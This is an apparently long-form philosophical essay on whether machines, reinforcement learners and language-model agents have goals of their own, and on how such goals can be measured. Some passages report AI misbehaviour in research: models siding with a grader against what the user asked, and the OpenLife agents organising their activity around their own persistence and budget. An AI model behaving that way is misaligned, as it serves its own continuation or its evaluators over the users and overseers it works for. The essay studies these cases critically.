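| Homeostat | Movements of its magnets | The switches keep stepping | Ashby set the limit |
| Simulated animal that can starve | Changes in a stored number | The program ends the run | A programmer wrote the rule |
| Bacterium | Its membrane, enzymes and other parts | It falls apart | Its chemistry can't continue |

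The homeostat regulates itself, but its existence doesn't depend on whether it succeeds. Ashby could have fitted a fuse that burned out whenever a magnet stayed past 45 degrees for a minute. The machine would then have kept running only if it succeeded, but that would have been because Ashby installed the fuse, and the machine still wouldn't have made any of its own magnets.

The simulated animal seems closer to having goals of its own, since it eats to keep its energy up and its run ends if it fails. But a programmer could make low energy harmless by deleting one line of code, without changing anything the animal had learned, whereas making sugar irrelevant to a bacterium would require rebuilding the bacterium.

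A critic can ask why chemistry should matter so much, since a sufficiently detailed simulation could include every molecule of the bacterium, with simulated enzymes building a simulated membrane. A defender of the view will answer that the simulated bacterium does nothing to maintain the computer that physically keeps it going. But a real bacterium doesn't maintain its sugar supply or the warmth of its pond either. Every system relies on some conditions it did nothing to produce, so self-maintenance looks like a matter of degree, and the view's defenders need to explain how much is enough.

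The biochemist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food. On the self-maintenance view this is a mistake, because the swim does nothing to keep the bacterium alive. This is a strength of the view, since a theory of goals should allow for mistakes. But the swimming loop makes no error, because it responds to a rising concentration and the concentration does rise. The loop's standard therefore differs from the one set by the bacterium's survival, and defenders of the view have to say which is the goal.

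Some goals also end the life of the animal that pursues them. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die. Defenders have extended the view to habits, which can maintain themselves as bodies do. Each cigarette strengthens the habit that leads to the next one, so smoking can have a standard of its own even while it harms the smoker. This may explain smoking, but a Pacific salmon makes the journey only once and has no habit to maintain. Its behaviour is easier to understand as inherited from earlier salmon that left offspring by doing the same.

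### Behaviour that is there because of its effects

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function, roughly because animals have hearts as a result of what earlier hearts pumped, whereas the noise explains nothing about why hearts exist. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed a general account along these lines in 1973. Ruth Millikan developed the idea for natural selection and Fred Dretske for learning. Applied to behaviour, the argument goes:

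1. Some features of a system are there because of the effects that features of the same kind had in the past.
2. Those effects set a standard. A heart that doesn't pump has failed, though it breaks no law of nature.
3. Learning can do this within one lifetime, because a learner keeps the behaviour that had the right effects.
4. A learned act can therefore have a standard whether or not anybody intended it to.

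Wright's version attributes functions to too many things. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) recounts the philosopher Christopher Boorse's example of a leaking gas hose whose fumes poison anyone who comes to mend it. The leak persists because it poisons people, but poisoning people isn't its function. Later accounts therefore tend to count only certain processes, such as selection and learning from feedback, as sources of functions.

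Having a function isn't enough for having a goal, since a heart has a function but no goal. Dretske's condition for having a goal was that a system learns to respond to some feature of the world through an internal state that correlates with that feature. A bird meets this condition when it learns to peck at red pellets. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, meets it too. AlexNet learns to output "panda" because certain internal patterns correlate with pictures of pandas, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

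Butlin's remedy is to ask whether the learning is sensitive to what an action leads to. During AlexNet's training, its answers don't affect which picture comes next, and the feedback only gives the right label. In reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation the agent faces next. Suppose a game offers a coin and a switch. Taking the coin earns 1 point and ends the game. Pressing the switch earns nothing, but it opens a room where the next move earns 5 points and ends the game. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's estimate of the switch's value rises towards 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, and it comes to prefer the switch. It now presses the switch because earlier presses led to the room, where it earned points. On Butlin's account, explanations of this kind attribute a goal to the whole system, because the points depended on a sequence of its actions.

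By this test, DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games at a human level, has goals. So do agents that have finished learning, because past learning still explains what they do. A planner whose programmer supplied a complete model of its environment has no goals, because it learned nothing. The homeostat probably has only functions, because it keeps a setting that brought its magnets back but stores no information about what its outputs lead to. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) goes further, arguing that systems that use a model of their environment to look ahead may reasonably count as acting for reasons.

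A defender of the historical view can accept that designers chose the points, because on this view a goal depends on why the behaviour persisted, whether or not the agent chose what made it persist. This has a surprising result in CoinRun, where only the coin earned a reward. The agent's goal is then the coin, or the reward, and the agent is failing to reach it when it runs past the coin to the wall. The historical view identifies what the agent's behaviour was for, but treating the wall as the goal would better predict the agent's next move.

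### A duplicate without a past

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man. Suppose the man was thirsty. The copy walks to a tap, reaches for a glass, and moves its hand if somebody moves the glass. It also needs water as badly as he did, and its cells are already renewing themselves. On Jonas's view and the self-maintenance view, the copy has goals from its first second, but on the historical view it has none, because none of its behavior arose from the effects of past behavior.

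Butlin accepts that the copy would not immediately be an agent. Since he thinks reinforcement learners become agents gradually as they learn, the copy could presumably become one too. Once it had drunk from the tap and learned from the result, later trips would have the right history. But this implies that the copy wasn't trying to get its first glass of water, even though it would have corrected every error on the way.

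Millikan replied in 1996 that human beings form a historical kind. We can expect one person's heart or desires to work like another's because both come from the same line of ancestors, whereas the copy resembles a person only by coincidence. A theory of the real kind therefore doesn't have to fit the copy. This is reasonable for the word "heart" but less convincing for "goal", because we want to know about the goals of machines and animals that have very different ancestors from ours.

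Machine learning offers a more realistic case. Engineers can record what a reinforcement learning agent does in each situation and train a second network to imitate it by supervised learning. Butlin says that the imitator isn't an agent, even if it behaves identically, because its training never responded to the results of its own actions. If engineers instead copy the original agent's file onto another computer, the copy presumably keeps the agent's goals, as a cutting keeps the functions of the plant it came from. Yet the imitator's behaviour also exists because it worked for the original. Butlin replies that this success explains only where the training data came from. The difference is real, but it's hard to see why so much should depend on it when the two networks press the same switch to reach the same room.

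### Evolution as a designer

Anyone who denies that machines have goals of their own because a designer set their standards has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to us, since evolution set ours. If the torpedo's goal belongs to someone else because it came from outside, then our hunger and fear shouldn't be ours either.

One response is that our goals belong to us because evolution is not an agent that could own them. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, applies Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows because of what it is, while a bed is for sleeping in only because people make and use it that way. If the bed catches fire, it burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Fourie treats advanced AI systems as complex artefacts whose ends people impose through design, training and deployment, even if the systems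 have rich internal feedback and modify themselves.

But shepherds bred collies to herd for their own purposes, and a collie that rounds up children still seems to want to do it. The breeders' intentions don't stop the dog from having the goal. Fourie could say that the breeders only altered an animal that already had ends by nature. That is true, but then the difference depends on being alive rather than on who shaped the goal.

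The self-maintenance view offers a better answer. Evolution determined which organisms survived, but it didn't make cells need food, and a programmer couldn't make them stop needing it. This answer applies more easily to needs than to the standards that an animal's feedback loops use. The girl who felt no pain needed to move away from the stove as much as anyone, but she lacked the signal that would have made her move. Evolution normally supplies that signal, much as a designer supplies a sensor.

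On the historical view, selection and training both give behaviour a purpose, so a trained agent's goals may be its own in the same sense as an animal's. The view also seems right to allow that a goal can be a system's own even if something else put it there. By the regress argument, no system chooses its last criterion for a reason, so if choosing it were necessary, nobody would have goals of their own. A goal must therefore be a system's own because of how the system came to hold it or what depends on it now.

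### The dispute over language-model agents

Other people wrote a language-model agent's instruction and trained its network, and its body consists of text files and rented computers. Much of the recent debate about whether such an agent has goals of its own is about which of these facts matter.

Changes in training have strengthened the historical case for goals. In 2022, Butlin argued that a model trained only to predict the next word isn't an agent. During that training its guesses never affect the text it reads next, so it can't learn to say one thing in order to make another possible. Developers now also train models by reinforcement on long tasks, where each command changes what the model reads afterwards and success depends on the whole sequence. This is the kind of learning Butlin requires. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* reports that in 2024 he already accepted some language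 agents as genuine agents, including the 25 characters of the simulated town Smallville. One of them had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the others and coordinated the event.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that certain existing AI systems have beliefs and desires under a wide range of theories of mental states. A language agent stores sentences about what it is trying to do, which affect its actions, and its actions make sense given those sentences. On this view, anyone who denies that the agent has desires has to name a further requirement for having them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject consciousness as that requirement, but don't claim to have proved their conclusion.

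Butlin uses an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, who imagined a man with an inner state that makes him turn on every radio he sees, though he sees no value in it and it connects with nothing else he cares about. The state steers his behaviour, but it seems wrong to call it a desire. Butlin concludes that desires must play a part in practical reasoning and come from a process that tends to make them fit together. For example, a person who keeps frustrating one desire by pursuing another will often change one of them. The Smallville characters reflect on their memories, but their designers fixed their goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can reply that the characters, unlike the man in Quinn's example, connect their goals with broader plans. The disagreement is then about whether these present connections are enough or whether the goals also need a history of adjusting to one another.

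Enactive philosophers, who explain mind through the activity of living bodies, deny that language models even have agency. *Incorporating Machine-Others* reports that in 2025 Barandiaran and Almendros applied the three conditions from 2009 to language models and found that the models meet none of them. People keep the models running, and the loss function, the measure of error used in training, is external to the models' operation. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that language models can't evaluate their outputs without relying on outside signals. This seems too strong, since a model can check its own argument and find a mistake. Depending on other people also doesn't by itself rule out having goals, since a patient on a ventilator depends on others and still has goals. The enactive case is more persuasive when it focuses on the consequences of failure. If the patient's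 body stops working, the patient dies, but if an agent fails to repair a login page, the model loses nothing it needs to exist.

Other critics question what the goals would belong to. *Position* (2025) argues that language-model agents struggle to meet any criteria for agency because the models at their core give them no stable identity. The same network can serve one user who wants a house sold quickly and another who wants the sale stopped. Goals that belonged to the network would contradict each other, while a goal that belonged to one conversation would disappear with the text and might change if somebody edited the instruction. Critics discussed in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) likewise say that these systems have no goal-directedness independent of their prompts.

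Experiments can show whether a model pursues the goal it is given. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how fully models use their abilities when a larger task requires them, and found that most fell short. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B as it moved around a grid. Its performance varied with the difficulty of the task and held up when irrelevant features changed, although objects that looked like goals distracted it. The structure of its internal states was also consistent with pursuing a goal. These results count against the claim that the model only imitates the language of goals, but they don't show that the goal was its own, because the experimenters supplied it. The models that sided with the grader in Højmark and colleagues' study are better evidence of a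 tendency that doesn't come from the prompt. Training had strengthened their tendency to side with the grader, and it sometimes overrode what the user asked.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the self-maintenance view. The researchers ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent organised its activity around its own persistence instead of an assigned task. Every call to the model used part of a monthly budget, and the researchers counted running out as death. At one point an agent was waking every five minutes and spending most of its daily budget on going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it named itself "sami" and rewrote the file that describes who it is, including a greeting for the next self to wake up. When posting and attempts to earn money failed, the agents changed their strategies,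 and the project eventually received its first outside income.

Masumori and colleagues don't claim to have created artificial life, and by the conditions of 2009 they are right to be cautious. The researchers opened accounts, repaired faults and decided that an empty budget means death, although running out of money does nothing to the model's weights. They also removed default instructions that discouraged self-preservation, and the underlying model had presumably been trained on a great deal of text about people who want to live. An agent's concern with its budget could therefore come from the set-up and from human writing.

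The agents revise the files that guide their later behaviour, an ability Butlin found missing in Smallville. A change to their policy lasts only if the same lesson recurs across several episodes. A goal that kept interfering with the others could fade in this way, though the same language model judges which outcomes were good. An experimenter could give such an agent two conflicting aims, neither about its budget, and run it for some months. If it repeatedly dropped the same aim under different prompts and with different starting files, the preference would be hard to attribute to any instruction, though it would still have come from training, as the collie's came from breeding.

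## Is the goal in the system or in the description of it?

An experimenter who gave an agent two conflicting aims would have to judge from its behaviour which one it had dropped. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", the 1943 paper on the torpedo, already relied on such judgements when it defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made interpretation central, arguing that a system has goals if people can predict it well by treating it as having them.

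In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it works as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. This prediction can fail if something stops the clock from working as designed. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires.

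In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett defined intentional systems as those whose behaviour this strategy can explain and predict at least sometimes. By 1981 he required it to predict their behaviour "reliably and voluminously", and held that any such system is a believer in the fullest sense. One of his examples is a thermostat, which turns off the boiler as soon as it "believes" the room has reached the temperature it "wants". He also applies the strategy to clams, lightning, and apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding spring has come.

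A natural objection is that this makes goals depend on the observer. A householder predicts what the thermostat will do by attributing wants to it, while an engineer with a wiring diagram predicts the same behavior without mentioning wants. The thermostat would then have a goal for the householder but not for the engineer, which would be strange.

### Patterns that exist whether or not anyone sees them

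Dennett replies that beliefs are objective, although an observer can detect them only by using the intentional stance. Like the intentional stance, astrology is a strategy for predicting people, but it fails no matter who uses it. So whether a strategy works depends on the world as well as on the person using it.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) makes this more precise with a picture of 900 dots, printed as alternating runs of ten black and ten white. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A message that gives the rule and lists any misprinted dots is much shorter. As misprints increase, the list grows, until using the rule saves no bits. Dennett calls a pattern real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

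The statement that a thermostat "keeps the room near 20 degrees" summarises thousands of readings, and it works because feedback cancels most of the weather's effect. Dennett makes a similar point about people in a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, where a Martian and an Earthling predict the same events in different ways. The Earthling's prediction comes true on every branching path the Martian has to chart, because the patterns in human affairs absorb physical disturbances that might as well be random.

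The Martian and the Earthling don't contradict each other. The harder case is two observers who both use the intentional stance and disagree. Suppose an animal chooses between two resting places on each of 100 days. One observer thinks it wants shade, and the other thinks it wants to be near water. Each predicts 90 of the choices correctly, but each gets a different ten wrong. Listing every choice takes 100 bits, while listing the ten exceptions to either rule takes about 50, plus a few more to state the rule.

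By Dennett's standard, both patterns are real, even though the observers make opposite predictions on 20 days. His reply shows that neither observer invented a pattern, but it doesn't show which goal the animal has. An experimenter could learn more by moving the water away from the shade. Perhaps the animal wants cool air, and a rule about air temperature would predict all 100 days. Dennett can also accept that if no further evidence would favour either rule, there is nothing left to find out.

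By this standard, almost anything still has a goal. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single physiological explanation covers all of those acts and no others. Describing them as food-seeking groups them in a way that physiology can't. A thermostat does poorly on this condition because one mechanism explains every time it closes its switch.

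### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They describe a "device" by how it reacts to its inputs, and an "agent" by the goal it pursues. An observer calculates how probable the system's behaviour would be under each description, then uses Bayes' rule to update the odds between the two.

In a simplified example, a robot makes ten moves through a maze, choosing among four directions each time. Every move is the best one for reaching a red balloon, one of four balloons in the maze. But the same moves could come from a table of reactions, such as "at a wall, after moving up, go left". The ten moves use five entries of the table, and each entry could have named any of the four directions, so only one table in 4⁵, or 1,024, would produce the robot's moves. Suppose that an agent makes the best move nine times in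 ten, and a device follows its table equally often.

| Explanation | Chance of the right goal or table | Chance of following it ten times | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1/4 | 0.35 | 0.087 |
| Device | 1/1,024 | 0.35 | 0.00034 |

If the observer began with even odds, they are now 256 to 1 in favour of an agent. (This ignores the goals and tables that fit badly.)

Orseau and colleagues ran a fuller version on a triangle in a grid world. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation made its moves about 940 times as probable as the device explanation did. When it ran in circles, the odds favoured the device explanation by hundreds of millions to one. When it moved at random, neither explanation fitted well, but the calculation still gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device, because agent and device were the only two options.

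A thermostat can be regarded as a borderline case because its reaction ("heat when the room is below the setting") and its goal ("keep the room near the setting") are about equally simple to describe. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is also purely reactive, but describing its reactions takes a huge list of numbers, while describing its goal takes a few words.

The result depends on which goals the observer considers. If the robot's observer had allowed for 4,096 possible goals instead of four, the same ten moves would have favoured a device by 4 to 1. In one grid-world trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation was about a trillion times better than the explanation that the triangle was an agent with one fixed goal. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to switch goals, the agent explanation became about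 700 trillion times better than the device explanation. They accept this dependence and call the probability subjective.

### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. By this definition, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They argue that Orseau and colleagues' method might count the rock as an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does.

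Their example is a mouse on ice, with a square on either side of it. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. The mouse chooses a direction but may slip the other way. Its chance of getting the cheese depends on the ice:

| Chance of slipping | Chooses right | Chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that wants the cheese and has had time to learn about the ice should turn right in the first case and left in the second, while a mouse that simply prefers turning right will turn right in both.

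Powers's test for a controlled variable disturbs the variable, whereas this test changes the effect of the system's action. A thermostat passes Powers's test because it counteracts the cold, but it fails this one. If somebody replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. Kenton and colleagues point out that designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. They say the same of most reinforcement learning agents, which would need retraining to adapt. Ashby's homeostat seems to pass without its designer, up to a point, since it kept changing its connections after he reversed one of them. A language-model agent may also pass with its weights fixed, if its context includes the information that a command now has a different effect.

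An experiment can test this criterion, but the result still depends on what the experimenter measures. If a model includes only the mouse's position and not the cheese, the method will label the position as the goal. Kenton and colleagues accept that a variable counts as a decision or a goal only relative to the variables in the model.

### How far a goal beats chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base their measure on Dennett's idea that goals are useful for prediction. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness. To score a system for a given goal, an observer imagines agents that pursue the goal with every possible degree of skill, but otherwise act as randomly as they can. The observer then picks the degree of skill that best predicts the system's choices. The score is how much better this prediction is than guessing:

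score = average of ln(predicted probability of the choice made) − ln(1 / number of options)

(For a series of choices, the observer adds up the scores.) Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, with each equally likely, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction is also 80 per cent, so the average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, and the score is 0.19. The same calculation gives these scores for other mice:

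| What the mouse does | Score for "reach the cheese" | Score for "go right" |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that avoids the cheese scores as high as one that seeks it, because both behaviors are equally unlikely to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give avoidance a negative score. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between heating and not heating gets the same 0.69 for each decision as the perfect mouse. By this measure, the thermostat is as goal-directed as it could be, while Orseau and colleagues find it borderline and Kenton and colleagues say it is not an agent by itself.

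If the cheese were always on the right, the mouse in the last row would score 0.69 for both goals, and its behaviour would give no reason to favour either one. The CoinRun agent's behaviour was similarly ambiguous until researchers moved the coin. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour only in the situations the system encounters, and suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

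Means and ends are also hard to separate. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices can affect a goal only through some intermediate variables, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the goal. If a mouse can get cheese only by reaching one square, it will always score at least as high for "reach the square" as for "get the cheese".

The best-scoring goal can even be narrower than the one an agent was built to pursue. MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the rewarded area in a grid world with a cliff and calculated the best policy for each size. As the area grew, the policy's score for the true reward fell because more ways of acting did well. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed higher because the policy went to the nearest rewarded squares, which made it look as though only those squares mattered.

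Any system that acts without randomness gets the maximum score for goal-directedness if the goal is to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against scoring a language model by the text it produces. They treat the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides. A low score may only mean that the observer tested the wrong goals.

### The case against an objective measure

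In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask what it means for a mouse to want cheese. The mouse might want this piece, any piece, or only cheese with olives. Each detail defines a slightly different goal, and an observer can always add another. Similarly, wanting to win a tennis match is a different goal from wanting to win it by a certain margin. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

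They also describe cases in which scores can mislead. A mouse may search hard in a grid that contains no cheese, but since nothing it does affects whether it gets any, it scores 0, the same as a mouse that wanders about. This is the problem of the person hunting for a pin that isn't there. The problem is less serious than it looks, because a score of 0 means only that there is no evidence, and an experimenter can get evidence by putting cheese in the grid. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that another method, which first measures what an agent can do, could help with some of the other cases.

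Behavior is harder to predict when two mice share the grid. If one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move then depends on how the other decides. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculations quickly become impractical, and that assuming the mice don't influence each other would simplify the calculations but give wrong predictions.

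Rajcic and Søgaard's argument shows that nobody can measure how goal-directed a system is until somebody lists the goals to test. But a measurement can depend on such a choice without being a matter of opinion. A car's speed is 60 miles an hour relative to the road and zero relative to its driver, and everyone who uses the same reference gets the same answer. Similarly, everyone who tests the right-turning mouse for the goal of reaching the cheese gets a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard want researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable.

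They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations of several agents, without first defining the agents' goals. They concede that the real population of agents keeps changing, so a simulation may soon be out of date. A researcher looking for persistence in a simulation must also decide what the agents are persisting in, and so still faces the problem of choosing a description.

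### Finding the stored standard

An engineer can open a thermostat and find the dial, which settles some questions that its behaviour leaves open. In the heated room, the heater's output was 9(20 − T), where T is the room's temperature. Another circuit could supply 180 − 9T, which is always the same amount of heat, without storing the number 20 anywhere. An engineer would have to look inside to tell the two circuits apart, because they heat the room identically.

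We can tell the two circuits apart by doubling each one's sensitivity to temperature. The first circuit now supplies 18(20 − T), so its target is still 20. The second supplies 180 − 18T, which is 18(10 − T), so its target has fallen to 10. With 10 degrees outside, the first room settles at about 19.5 degrees and the second at 10. Only the first circuit has a separate part that holds the standard.

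A stored number doesn't determine what the standard is about, as the example of the thermometer over the lamp showed. Rajcic and Søgaard give a similar example of a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. A stored number also doesn't show whether the goal is a means or an end. The reference value for the soldier's arm wouldn't show that he was pointing at a helicopter.

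Nothing in a trained network is labelled as its goal, so researchers use probes, which are small programs trained to predict some fact from a network's internal numbers. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained probes to predict each network's task from its weights. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because networks can achieve the same goal in many different ways.

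That conclusion is too strong. The weights determine what a network does, so running it on examples of both tasks would presumably reveal which one it performs. The information was in the weights, but these probes missed it. The networks also only sorted points into groups, which is a poor test of whether an agent that acts over time stores a goal. Many probes read a network's activity while it works, not its weights. Rajcic and Søgaard criticise an earlier study by Xu and Rivera that read activity, arguing that goal-directedness may look different inside each system.

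Researchers may also probe for the wrong thing. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a 2024 study of mice whose brain cells tracked how far the animals had got through a task. They argue that a mouse need not represent the goal itself to reach it. Researchers might therefore find nothing if they probed such an animal for the goal, even though a probe for progress would succeed.

The 2026 study of GPT-OSS-20B on a grid had a more positive result, since the structure of the model's internal states was consistent with pursuing the goal it had been given. But a probe can detect a goal's location even if the model never uses that information to choose its moves. A stronger test is to change the stored value and see whether the behaviour follows, as one can with a thermostat. Researchers would have good evidence of a reference value if they altered only the network activity that seemed to represent the goal's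 location, and the model then went to the new location from many different starting points.
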